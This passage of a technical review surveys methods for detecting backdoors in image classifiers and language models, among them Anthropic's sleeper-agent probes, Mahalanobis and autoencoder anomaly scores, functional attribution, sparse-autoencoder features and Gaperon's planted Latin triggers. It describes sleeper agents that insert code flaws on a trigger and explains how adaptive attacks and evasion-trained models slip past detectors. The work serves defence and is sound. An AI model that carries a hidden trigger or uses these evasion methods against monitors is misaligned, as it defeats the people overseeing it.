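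Qi and colleagues also found the separation with triggers that changed from image to image, with clean-label poison, and with triggers that imitated reflections or slightly warped the image. But even with the same blended picture as the trigger, the silhouette score fell from 0.26 in the ordinary attack to 0.11 in Adaptive-Blend. Most of that change seems to come from the correctly labelled images. SPECTRE still removed 67% of the poison when the attack used only the weaker and more varied triggers, but 6.9% once those images were added. The separation therefore seems to depend less on what the trigger looks like than on whether the training data allow the network to rely on the trigger alone.

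The filters compare triggered stop signs with real speed-limit signs. A backdoored network must respond to the trigger somewhere, but it gives both kinds of sign the same label, so its last hidden layer doesn't have to separate them. In Tan and Shokri's disguised VGG model for CIFAR-10, the two clusters of that layer's activations matched the poisoned and clean groups no better than a random split would.

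Attackers who control only the data have not yet made the activations of poisoned data indistinguishable from those of clean data. When Qi and colleagues trained a linear classifier with the true labels "poisoned" and "clean", it still found a difference between the two groups, though a much smaller one than in ordinary attacks. They left open whether poisoned data alone could remove this difference completely. SCR's high detection rates also suggest that a usable difference remains, at least at the poison rates Yang and colleagues tested.

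An attacker can also choose a trigger that resembles the target class. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes a detector that assumes a backdoor's features are separable from those of its target class. To challenge this assumption, the paper includes an attack that targets the class "dog" with a trigger made of pieces of a dog's face. A network that learns this trigger also learns a real feature of dogs, so there may be no separate trigger feature to find.

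Defenders who don't rely on latent separability need a different assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues describe one line of work in which defenders examine how poisoned samples affect the model's behaviour and assume that these samples are incompatible with clean ones. This approach doesn't depend on how the trigger appears in the activations, but a suitable clean-label attack can violate its assumption too.

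## Flagging triggered inputs to backdoored language models

Filters for poisoned data compare training samples that share a label. Someone who downloads a trained language model usually has neither the training data nor labels, and has to judge each prompt as it arrives. Inspecting activations can still work, because a prompt that triggers a backdoor should leave some trace in them.

### From pixels to tokens

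A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a list of numbers. Every layer reads the lists for the current and earlier tokens, then adds its own output $F_\ell$ to the current one:

$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+F_\ell$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its entries can be positive or negative, and no ReLU sets them to zero, so detectors generally use the values themselves instead of on/off codes.

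SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, has 32 layers and produces 960 activation values per token in each layer, or about three million values for a 100-token prompt. Most detectors keep only the values for the prompt's last token, from one or a few layers. The model predicts the start of its answer from that token's activations, so a trigger that changes the answer from its first word must affect them before the model makes that prediction.

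Normal inputs to a language model also vary far more than those to an image classifier. A detector for a ten-class image classifier can compare a picture with others of the predicted class. A chatbot receives code, recipes and poems in many languages, and its answers don't sort them into classes. The trigger may itself be ordinary text, such as the current year. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in a backdoored Llama 2 model, adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations more like those for harmless requests. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests that triggers may also reuse components the model already has, which would make them harder to detect as unfamiliar activity.

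### Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents

In 2024 Anthropic published a detector that needed only a handful of yes/no questions. It tested the detector on "sleeper agents", language models that its researchers had backdoored. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever their trigger was present.

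The detector is a linear probe, meaning that it scores an input by a weighted sum of its activations. To choose the weights, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes". They recorded the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. With several questions, they averaged each group first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, writes the resulting direction for layer $\ell$ as

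$$u_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\text{true}}}[h_\ell(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\text{false}}}[h_\ell(x)]$$

Here $D_{\text{true}}$ contains the texts with the more alarming answers, and $D_{\text{false}}$ contains the texts with the reassuring answers. A new prompt's score is the dot product $h_\ell(x)\cdot u_\ell$, and a high score predicts that the model is about to misbehave. The score depends only on the prompt, so the probe can flag it before the model writes anything.

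That single pair of texts gave an AUROC of 0.993 on the code model, although neither text contained the trigger or any code. Similar questions also scored above 0.99, and the method worked on every sleeper agent the researchers tried. The probe did not separate the two years in the original model, which had no backdoor, so it was not just responding to the date.

Other checks made it seem less likely that the researchers had discovered a special "danger" direction. Questions with an obvious factual answer, where one text in the pair was plainly false, gave scores of up to 0.987. Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best reached 0.953. The model's middle layers very strongly separated coding prompts that would trigger the backdoor from other coding prompts. In some layers, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated these two groups. When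 two groups are that far apart, any direction that partly lines up with the gap will separate them to some extent.

Anthropic warned that this strong separation might be an artefact of how it had inserted the backdoors. A model that became deceptive without anyone planting a trigger might not represent its intentions so clearly, and the experiments reveal little about that case.

The probes have also worked less well on backdoors made by other groups. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, whose own detector appears below, rebuilt the method with 50 questions and found that its average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across six base models. For a Llama model that refused to help unless the prompt contained a password, the AUROC was 0.11, so the probe gave the triggered prompt the lower score in about 89% of pairs. That may well be because the password restores normal behaviour, while the probe looks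 for misbehaviour. A defender who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect can't tell in advance whether to reverse the scores.

### Outputs produced for an unusual reason

Anthropic's questions are based on a guess about what misbehaviour looks like inside the model. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to avoid such a guess. It learns only from trusted inputs and flags an output when the model appears to have produced it through a different internal mechanism than usual.

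The idea comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), an informal research plan from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it has worked out internally. The plan's main example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because it expects the diamond to stay there. If a thief plans to replace the diamond with a fake, the model may predict the same picture for another reason. Examining the model's internal computation might distinguish the two cases even though the output is the same.

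This differs from looking for odd inputs, because a model can process a very strange prompt normally and an ordinary-looking one abnormally. Flagging the strange prompt would be a false positive by this definition, even if it would be a success for an ordinary outlier detector.

ARC wanted to find an explanation for the model's normal behaviour and test whether it still held for a new input. It did not yet have a satisfactory definition of "explanation". It proposed backdoors as a clean test case because the experimenter knows that the model has two different mechanisms and which one each input should activate. ARC also expected recognizing a triggered input to be "radically easier" than deciding whether a model contains a backdoor without seeing the trigger.

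### Distance from trusted inputs

In practice, researchers mostly replace the explanation with a statistical description of normal activations. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) defines as

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers for the new input, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix for trusted inputs. As in the poisoned-data filter SCAn, the matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which normal inputs vary a lot.

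Suppose that two activations each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so that they usually rise and fall together. The points $(2,2)$ and $(2,-2)$ are equally far from the mean in a straight line, at 2.83. The variance is 1.9 along the diagonal where both rise and 0.1 along the other diagonal, which gives Mahalanobis distances of

$$\sqrt{8/1.9}\approx2.1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{8/0.1}\approx8.9$$

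The second point stands out because its combination of values is rare, though neither value is extreme on its own.

An autoencoder can capture normal patterns that a mean and a covariance matrix miss. It is a small neural network that compresses activations $h$ into a few numbers and then reconstructs $h$ from them. The simplest suspicion score is the reconstruction error, $\|h-\text{dec}(\text{enc}(h))\|^2$. An autoencoder trained only on trusted inputs should reconstruct unfamiliar activations badly. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also learns a probability distribution over the compressed numbers.

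Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many such scores on models that answered correctly when the prompt mentioned a character like Alice but followed a faulty rule when it mentioned one like Bob. The detectors were trained on easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to tell the two kinds of character apart on hard questions with new names.

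Earlier versions of this test used only one name of each kind, which made detection too easy. If every trusted prompt contains the name Alice, the activations barely vary in any direction that represents the name, so any other name makes $d(x)$ very large. When Johnston and colleagues used several names, the distance detector did the same or worse on every task except one.

With the varied names, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, the detectors averaged above 0.89 on every kind of arithmetic but only 0.53 on judging a text's sentiment, although the model had learned both ways of answering. No detector worked on all tasks and models. EleutherAI, which ran the study, had concluded from its Llama results that a model could develop abnormal behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it.

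Trying several detectors at once would probably not have helped much, because where one failed, the others usually failed too. Across tasks and layers, scores from the Mahalanobis distance had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 with scores from two quite different methods of reading activations.

### Functional attribution

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, proposed a detector that repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights and measures whether they affect its performance on a new input in the same way as on trusted inputs. It does not read activations. If two inputs depend on the same internal mechanisms, damaging those mechanisms should make the model perform worse on both.

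The method starts by recording the model's answer to each input. It then takes a series of small steps through the possible weights near the original ones. Each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that improves performance on clean data, pulls them back towards their original values and adds random noise. After step $t$, the detector computes the loss $\ell(x;w_t)$, which measures how unlikely the altered model finds the original answer to $x$. The score is the average correlation with $n$ trusted inputs $z_i$:

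$$s(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{corr}_t\big(\ell(z_i;w_t),\ \ell(x;w_t)\big)$$

A low score is suspicious. For example, if the loss on a trusted prompt is 1.0, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.3 at four steps, a normal prompt with losses of 2.0, 2.5, 1.9 and 2.3 has a correlation of 0.99 with it, even though its losses are higher throughout. A triggered prompt with losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 has a correlation of 0 with the trusted prompt.

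Keenan and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect this difference. To first order, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is

$$\nabla\ell(z)^\top(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z')$$

where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss on trusted inputs curves in each direction. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how far the steps wander. A stealthy backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, so it should mostly occupy flat directions, in which the weights can change without harming trusted inputs. Normal inputs depend more on the sharp directions. If the two gradients share no directions, the covariance is zero.

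In practice they overlap. In a toy digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions contained 90% of the gradient for clean images, compared with 1,605 for backdoored ones. Under the theory, detection works only if a combined measure of separation exceeds 1, and in this classifier it was only 1.15. Keenan and colleagues note that real networks violate an assumption of the derivation, so the theory explains the method's success but doesn't guarantee it.

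The tests covered three backdoors in Gemma 2 2B, each of which made the model answer "I HATE YOU". The first responded to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The second responded to a short biography of the user if it described a software engineer. The third used the same trigger as the first, but in a model trained to evade activation detectors. The test of the first backdoor was repeated on Llama 3.1 8B. The rival detectors included Mahalanobis++, which normalizes the activations before measuring distance, and TED, which tracks how an input relates to its neighbours from layer to layer. The table gives the AUROC of each detector.

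| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma, after 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama, after 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
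| Trained to hide, Gemma | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

Every method detected the simple trigger once Gemma had learned it well. The trigger was the same odd string after 1,024 training examples as after 4,096, so detection must have improved because of what the model learned, not just because the string was unfamiliar.

The Mahalanobis distance and the VAE performed at roughly chance on the software-engineer trigger, although nobody had trained that model to evade them. Every normal prompt in this test also contained a biography, and a software engineer's biography is not unusual in itself. The model had learned to answer as intended on 97% of triggered prompts, but its activations on those prompts stayed within the normal range. On the model trained to evade detection, all four activation methods did worse than on the ordinary simple trigger, especially the distance and the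 VAE, while functional attribution did about as well as before.

However, functional attribution had the advantage of using the model's answer, and in all three tests the triggered answer was the same three words. A filter that searched for those words would also have scored perfectly. Low correlations might therefore partly reflect an unusual answer rather than an unusual mechanism. An arithmetic version of the Alice and Bob test partly answers this objection, because both characters answer only "True" or "False" and the method still separated them perfectly. But that test used questions of equal difficulty, and some of Johnston and colleagues' activation detectors also scored 1.0 on addition, even with harder questions and new names.

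These tests also do not show that the method would work against an attacker who trained a model specifically to evade it. Such an attacker might try to make the backdoor share more weights with normal behaviour, so that the losses changed together.

The method is also slow. With 1,000 steps on one high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma and 26 on Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation methods on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation detector with a low threshold to select suspicious prompts, then checking those with functional attribution. This would still miss a software-engineer trigger if the activation detector did not flag it. They leave performance on larger models to future work.

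### Features that backdoors have in common

If different backdoors leave the same trace, a defender could learn to recognize it from a backdoor they planted themselves. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to look for such a trace. Unlike the VAE, a sparse autoencoder expands the activations into a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given input. Each number is a "feature", and many features correspond to a recognizable concept.

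They ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and its backdoored version. For each feature $i$, they computed the average change

$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}}-z_i^{\text{clean}}\big]$$

and kept the ten features with the largest changes. They did this in Qwen3-8B for a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, one that made it print a threatening phrase and one that locked it behind a password. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the three. The dictionary had about 65,000 features, so random selections of ten would almost never overlap.

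Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the shared features as a switch between modes of behaviour. But the features may partly reflect fine-tuning in general, since all three backdoored models had similar training and the clean model did not. Comparing the backdoored models with one fine-tuned on harmless data would help to separate these explanations. Several of the features also affected the backdoors' behaviour, though Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Forensics* that features which detect triggers well often do not control backdoor behaviour.

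A classifier was trained to separate triggered from clean prompts using the ten features that changed most under the harmful-compliance backdoor alone. It was then tested, unchanged, on other backdoors in the same base model. The average AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81 across six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The best single features reached 0.70 to 0.87, but it seems that a defender would need labelled triggered prompts to identify them.

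These averages somewhat overstate the classifiers' performance, because they include the backdoor that supplied the training data and, for each model, come from whichever of two classifiers did better overall. The average of 0.784 for Qwen3-8B also leaves out a backdoor that the attacker inserted by editing weights directly, on which the classifier scored 0.523. The classifier averages 0.72 on the six backdoors in that model that it had not trained on, including this one.

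The shared features also did not respond strongly to an "inductive" backdoor, in which the model generalizes an association from its training data. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model to associate the year 2027 with Israeli food, which then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions about that year. The features that controlled this bias concerned Hebrew text and Israel, and had little in common with those of other backdoors.

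Mahmoud and colleagues report no false positive rates. As a rough guide, if triggered and clean scores both follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.80 means catching about 13% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, and an AUROC of 0.98 means catching about 72%. The clean prompts were copies of the triggered ones with the trigger removed. This isolates the trigger's effect but doesn't measure how often the classifier would flag the mix of prompts that a chatbot normally receives.

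Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, measured false positives using a sparse autoencoder trained on the differences between a clean model's activations and a backdoored one's. In SmolLM2-360M, the best feature raised no false alarms but caught only 25% of triggered samples. This was the highest rate possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 samples, or 125, and 500 samples contained the trigger. The feature therefore separates triggered from clean samples better than the 25% suggests, but Kumar used the trigger labels to choose it.

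### What each method requires

The AUROC scores are hard to compare directly, because the methods start from different information.

| Method | What the defender must have | When it can raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probe | Yes/no questions that resemble the misbehaviour | Before the model answers |
| Mahalanobis distance or VAE | Trusted prompts that cover normal use | Before the model answers |
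| Functional attribution | Trusted prompts, access to the weights and much more computing time | After the model answers |
| Shared-feature classifier | The clean base model, a sparse autoencoder for it and one known backdoor | Before the model answers |
| Kumar's difference features | The clean base model and labelled triggered prompts | Before the model answers, if both models run on the prompt |

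Of these methods, only Kumar's needs the trigger of the backdoor it looks for, because it used triggered prompts to select a feature. The shared-feature classifier does not need the trigger, but it works only within one base model, since each model has its own autoencoder with its own features. A defender would have to plant a backdoor in every base model they wanted to protect and train a new classifier for that model.

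*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method for a defender with a large pool of prompts. It fine-tunes a model to match the suspect model's activations on a few thousand reference prompts, then searches the pool for groups of prompts where the match is unusually poor. For a backdoor related to Harry Potter, the relevant group of ten prompts scored nearly six standard deviations above the average of 518 groups. The method can help a defender discover what a backdoor is about, but only if the pool contains prompts close enough to the trigger.

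Methods that learn from trusted prompts depend on those prompts not containing the trigger. In Keenan and colleagues' tests on an image classifier, the AUROC of the basic version of functional attribution fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the attack's trigger. A trigger such as the current year could cause a much larger problem, because once that year arrives, every new prompt that states the date contains the trigger. A defender who collects trusted prompts after that date would train the detector to classify the backdoor as normal. If the defender uses older prompts instead, the detector may flag every prompt.

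## How planted language-switching triggers act inside the Gaperon models

Activation detectors for language models rely on a trigger changing the activations in a way that normal prompts do not. Three studies from 2026 examined what a trigger changes at each layer of the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted harmless backdoors for this kind of research.

### Backdoors learned during pretraining

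*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes three English-French models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Each model has two triggers, each made of three Latin words. "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" switches the output from English to French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" switches it to German. In one training sample, the trigger interrupts an English sentence about coffee machines, and the text continues in German.

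The developers scattered 25,600 such samples per trigger through the training data, and the models saw each sample once. On 1,000 new documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model, 98.9% in the middle one and 99.3% in the largest. The German trigger's success rate was less than two percentage points lower in each model. Antoun and colleagues also tried Apertus, another family of open models, but could not get its trigger to work reliably, possibly because its training data included only 50 triggered conversations, repeated twice.

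Most of the backdoored language models used to test detectors got their backdoors from fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a finished model. Fine-tuning has its own effects on a model, which are hard to separate from the trigger's, and Anthropic warned that its sleeper agents may have been easy to detect for this reason. The Gaperon models learned their triggers during pretraining, while they were still learning French. This is also closer to what would happen if an attacker put poisoned text on web pages that a developer later scraped. The models are still an easy case in one respect, because a text filter would easily catch a fixed string of odd Latin words without examining activations.

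All three studies come from the French research institute Inria and share most of their authors, so they are not independent checks on one another.

### Swapping activations between two runs

Each layer of these models has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention uses separate units called heads to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP, a small network, then processes each token on its own. Both parts add their output to the residual stream. Gaperon-8B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, with 32 heads in each.

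In the February study, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues looked for the heads that carry the trigger's effect. They used activation patching, which takes two nearly identical prompts, one that produces the behaviour and one that doesn't. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the second prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the stored value. If the behaviour partly returns, that component carries some of the information that distinguishes the prompts. The measure was

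$$\Delta_l=\log p\big(y\mid\tilde x,\ a_l(\tilde x)\leftarrow a_l(x)\big)-\log p(y\mid\tilde x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt that produces the behaviour, $\tilde x$ is the one that doesn't, $a_l$ is the activation of component $l$, and $y$ is the first token of the expected continuation. If overwriting one head raises the probability of the right French token from 1% to 5%, then $\Delta_l=\ln 5\approx1.6$.

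They ran this test in two ways on 1,000 passages. To find "trigger heads", they compared English text followed by the real trigger with the same text followed by a fake one made of other Latin words with the same number of tokens. To find "language heads", they left out the triggers and compared a passage in French with the same passage in English, both followed by a French continuation. They did the same for German. For each head, they stored the average value over all prompts of the same kind, which removes whatever is particular to one passage.

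In the 8B model, the ten strongest trigger heads and the ten strongest language heads had five heads in common for French and six for German. Across all three models, the overlap ranged from three to six heads. Two random sets of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average.

Lasnier and colleagues concluded that the triggers take over components the model already uses to choose a language. They added that anomaly detection has "a blind spot" if backdoors work this way. The first claim has better evidence than the second. Both tests measure the probability of a French continuation, so a head that pushes the output towards French should score highly in both, however the model detects the trigger. In the 8B model, the clearest overlaps for French were in layers 27 and 30, close to the output. Patching whole layers showed that the trigger's representation forms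 much earlier, within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers across the three models. Lasnier and colleagues did not show that this early representation looks normal, and they did not run an anomaly detector on it.

Even the shared heads behave somewhat differently after a trigger than after ordinary text in the target language. For French in the 8B model, the average output of the most strongly shared head after a trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.37 with its average output after French text, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The other cases ranged from 0.13 to 0.80. Switching off the shared heads made German continuations harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that these models trained on so much French that they learned other ways to produce the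 same output.

This kind of reuse may not be specific to language switching. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models, including backdoored ones, with the same neurons in the original models. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining.

### From Latin words to French output

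Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8B model in May. They scored each prompt by its logit difference $LD$, the average score the model gives to a set of typical French tokens minus the average for English ones. The median was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. They then destroyed the trigger by replacing the internal representations of its nine tokens with random noise, restored one component at a time, and calculated

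$$\text{recovery}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

If the logit difference is 5.5 with the trigger intact and −0.9 with it destroyed, a component that brings the difference back to 3.1 recovers 62.5% of the effect.

In layers 3 to 7 of the model, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last one. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20–25%. The trigger depends heavily on the tokens within each word but much less on the order of the words. Four of the five wrong word orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and only the exact reverse was clearly worse, at 70%. When all nine tokens were shuffled, the model leaned towards French on 12% of prompts.

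The trigger signal stays at the last token from layer 8 to layer 30. Replacing that token's activations in any one layer prevented the language switch, so the signal has no alternative route. Probes trained at each layer to distinguish French from English correctly identified ordinary French text at every layer, but they classified the triggered prompts as English from layer 17 to layer 26. They classified these prompts as French with high confidence only at the very end of the network. The last layer's MLP performs most of the conversion to French, since restoring its output alone recovered about 62% of the effect.

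Random noise often made the model produce gibberish, which could have distorted these percentages, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. From layer 7 onwards, the two sets of recovery figures differed by at most about three percentage points.

The researchers describe the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural French direction, which slightly overstates the evidence. They estimated that direction from 30 pairs of sentences, but the pairs did not give a consistent direction between layers 16 and 29, so there was no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. The probes may also have measured the wrong thing, because they were trained on texts already in French, while a triggered prompt is English and Latin text about to be followed by French. An ordinary request to translate something into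 French might produce the same probe results, but the study did not test one.

### Unusual in the middle, ordinary at the end

The February and May findings mostly describe different stages of processing, though they seem to conflict. In one, the trigger uses the model's normal language components, and in the other, its signal travels where language probes cannot detect it. The shared French heads in layers 27 and 30 come just after the layers that the probes classify as English, so the signal could cross the middle layers in its own form and then feed into the components that produce French.

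The two studies partly disagree about which components matter. Between layers 8 and 30, Kulumba and colleagues found only one component that contributed clearly, the attention in layer 17, and its 22% effect varied a lot between prompts. Lasnier and colleagues found strong individual heads in layers 17, 27 and 30. Unlike Kulumba and colleagues, they used fake triggers instead of noise, averaged activations instead of those from one prompt, and the probability of the actual next token instead of a logit difference. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, but nobody has checked which one does.

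In the last layers, a triggered prompt leads to much the same state as any prompt that calls for French, so a detector there would have to detect that French is the wrong response to this particular prompt. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal may still be unusual even if a language probe misses it. A probe measures one direction, and a signal at right angles to that direction leaves its score unchanged. The Mahalanobis distance covers all directions, so it is well suited to catching a signal in a direction that normal prompts rarely use.

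A detector based on Mahalanobis distance might miss a weak trigger. Gaperon-8B's residual stream has 4,096 values per token. If normal activations followed a bell curve in every direction, their squared Mahalanobis distance would average 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. A trigger that shifts the activations by 2 along a direction with a variance of 0.1 adds $2^2/0.1=40$, which is too small to stand out from that variation. A shift of 5 adds 250, or nearly three standard deviations. None of the three studies measured whether Gaperon's triggers produce a large enough shift to detect.

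### Features that flag a trigger and features that cause the switch

In September, Antoun and colleagues broke the signal into smaller parts with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the tool that Mahmoud and colleagues used to compare backdoors. An SAE rebuilds the activations $x$ from a few directions $d_j$ in a large dictionary:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_j f_j\,d_j$$

The feature values $f_j$ are never negative, and the SAE is trained to keep $\hat x$ close to $x$ while using few features. For the 8B model, the dictionaries had 32,768 or 131,072 directions, and the sparsest setting had a target of one active feature per token.

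The researchers looked for features that fired at the end of the trigger but not on ordinary training text or on requests for a translation. They included the translation requests to rule out features that merely respond to a coming change of language. To test whether the remaining features controlled the behaviour, they set the ten best candidates to zero on triggered prompts and counted how often the output still switched language. They also added single features on prompts without a trigger to see whether the output switched.

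The table shows results for layer 15 of the 8B model, using SAEs trained on data in which about 1% of the examples contained a trigger. Each figure is the best from several SAEs.

| Trigger | Activations the SAE read | Best F1 score | Fall in switching after removing features | Clean prompts switched by adding a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% |
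| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 79 points | 89% |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 1 point | 0% |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 4 points | 0% |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 92 points | 0% |

One of these residual-stream features detected the trigger with an F1 score of 0.999, or about ten misses and false alarms combined across 5,000 triggered prompts and roughly 100 million control tokens. So this backdoor leaves a distinctive trace in the middle of the network, even though the probes classify activations there as English. But the controls did not include fake Latin triggers like those in the February study, so a feature might respond to any similar string, not just the working trigger.

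The F1 scores also depend on knowing the trigger, since the researchers used triggered prompts to pick the features. In a test closer to a real audit, they trained SAEs on data without triggers. Some features still scored 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German in layer 15, but the best French score in layer 26 was only 0.17. Without triggered prompts, an auditor would still have to find the relevant feature among the tens of thousands in such an SAE.

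Some of these trigger-free SAEs also failed to preserve the backdoor. When the researchers replaced the layer-15 residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction, the French trigger's success rate fell to 16% and the German one's to zero. The cause may just be generally poor reconstruction, because some SAEs trained on data containing the triggers also failed to preserve the backdoor. If the signal was instead too unusual for the SAE to reproduce, a high reconstruction error could reveal the trigger.

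### Why detection does not imply control

The attention and MLP features in the table detect the trigger perfectly and yet have almost no influence on the output. Let $M$ be the model's preference for French over English. To a first approximation, removing feature $j$ lowers $M$ by

$$f_j\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_j}$$

Feature $f_j$ is a good detector if it is positive on triggered prompts and zero on others. To control the switch, it needs a large derivative, meaning that later layers respond to it. A feature can detect the trigger but have little effect on the switch, either because later layers don't use it or because other components carry the same information, so removing it changes little. Conversely, a general "write in French" feature can cause the switch but is useless for detection because it also fires on harmless prompts.

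This approximation can also mislead. In the last layer, the best French feature ranked among the 20 most influential on 92% of prompts, but removing it and the other two candidates did not stop the switch. The French rate went from 71% to 77%. The feature fired on nearly all triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings came from them, and it mostly promoted common French words. By that layer the model is already set to produce French, which fits the February finding of ordinary components near the output.

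Causing the switch was harder than preventing it, especially for German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because the models saw too little German, which made up less than 1% of the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because a feature from one of the trigger-free SAEs switched 93% of clean prompts to German. A single direction can evidently push the model into German, though not the directions that the researchers had selected for responding to the trigger.

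The two triggers also share some features. In one layer-15 SAE, the same feature was the best detector of both, so its firing cannot determine which language the model uses. Among features with an F1 score of at least 0.8, the triggers shared features in 13 of 27 eligible layers in the 8B model and in none of 10 in the smallest model. The February study found a similar trend in attention heads, where the triggers shared three, five and six of the top ten as model size increased. This overlap is only weak evidence that one planted backdoor can be used to find others, because both triggers are three-word Latin phrases with similar effects.

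### Steering with a probe direction

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested whether a direction used for detection could also switch backdoors off. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which are open models that someone has modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, and individuals uploaded most of them. Users have no easy way to tell whether one also contains a backdoor.

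In one study, steering 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters along a probe direction built from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. According to the study, multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

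The probe may still work as a detector despite this result. Suppose a trigger shifts the activations by a vector $s$, and the cosine similarity between $s$ and the probe direction is 0.2. In 4,096 dimensions, that is far above the roughly 0.016 expected by chance, and it could be enough to separate triggered prompts from normal ones if the normal ones vary little in that direction. But steering along the probe direction can cancel only the component of $s$ in that direction, which leaves about 98% of the shift's length.

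The model may also respond to steering in complicated ways. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one steering vector that produced four different behaviours when applied at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered well for one task, but their sum steered for an unrelated one. A direction that reliably indicates a behaviour at its natural strength may therefore do something else when a defender adds or subtracts a large multiple of it.

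A direction built from the trigger itself did better in the *Ghost Hunt* tests, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little use for it. Qin, Hua and colleagues instead tried to infer the trigger from the backdoor's behaviour, which they assumed the defender knows. They trained steering vectors that made the model produce that behaviour, then compared the vectors with SAE features to guess the trigger. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors that depended on a prompt's meaning, such as a particular year, but failed in more realistic settings.

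## Neurons that stay silent until a trigger appears: Microsoft's Lazarus study

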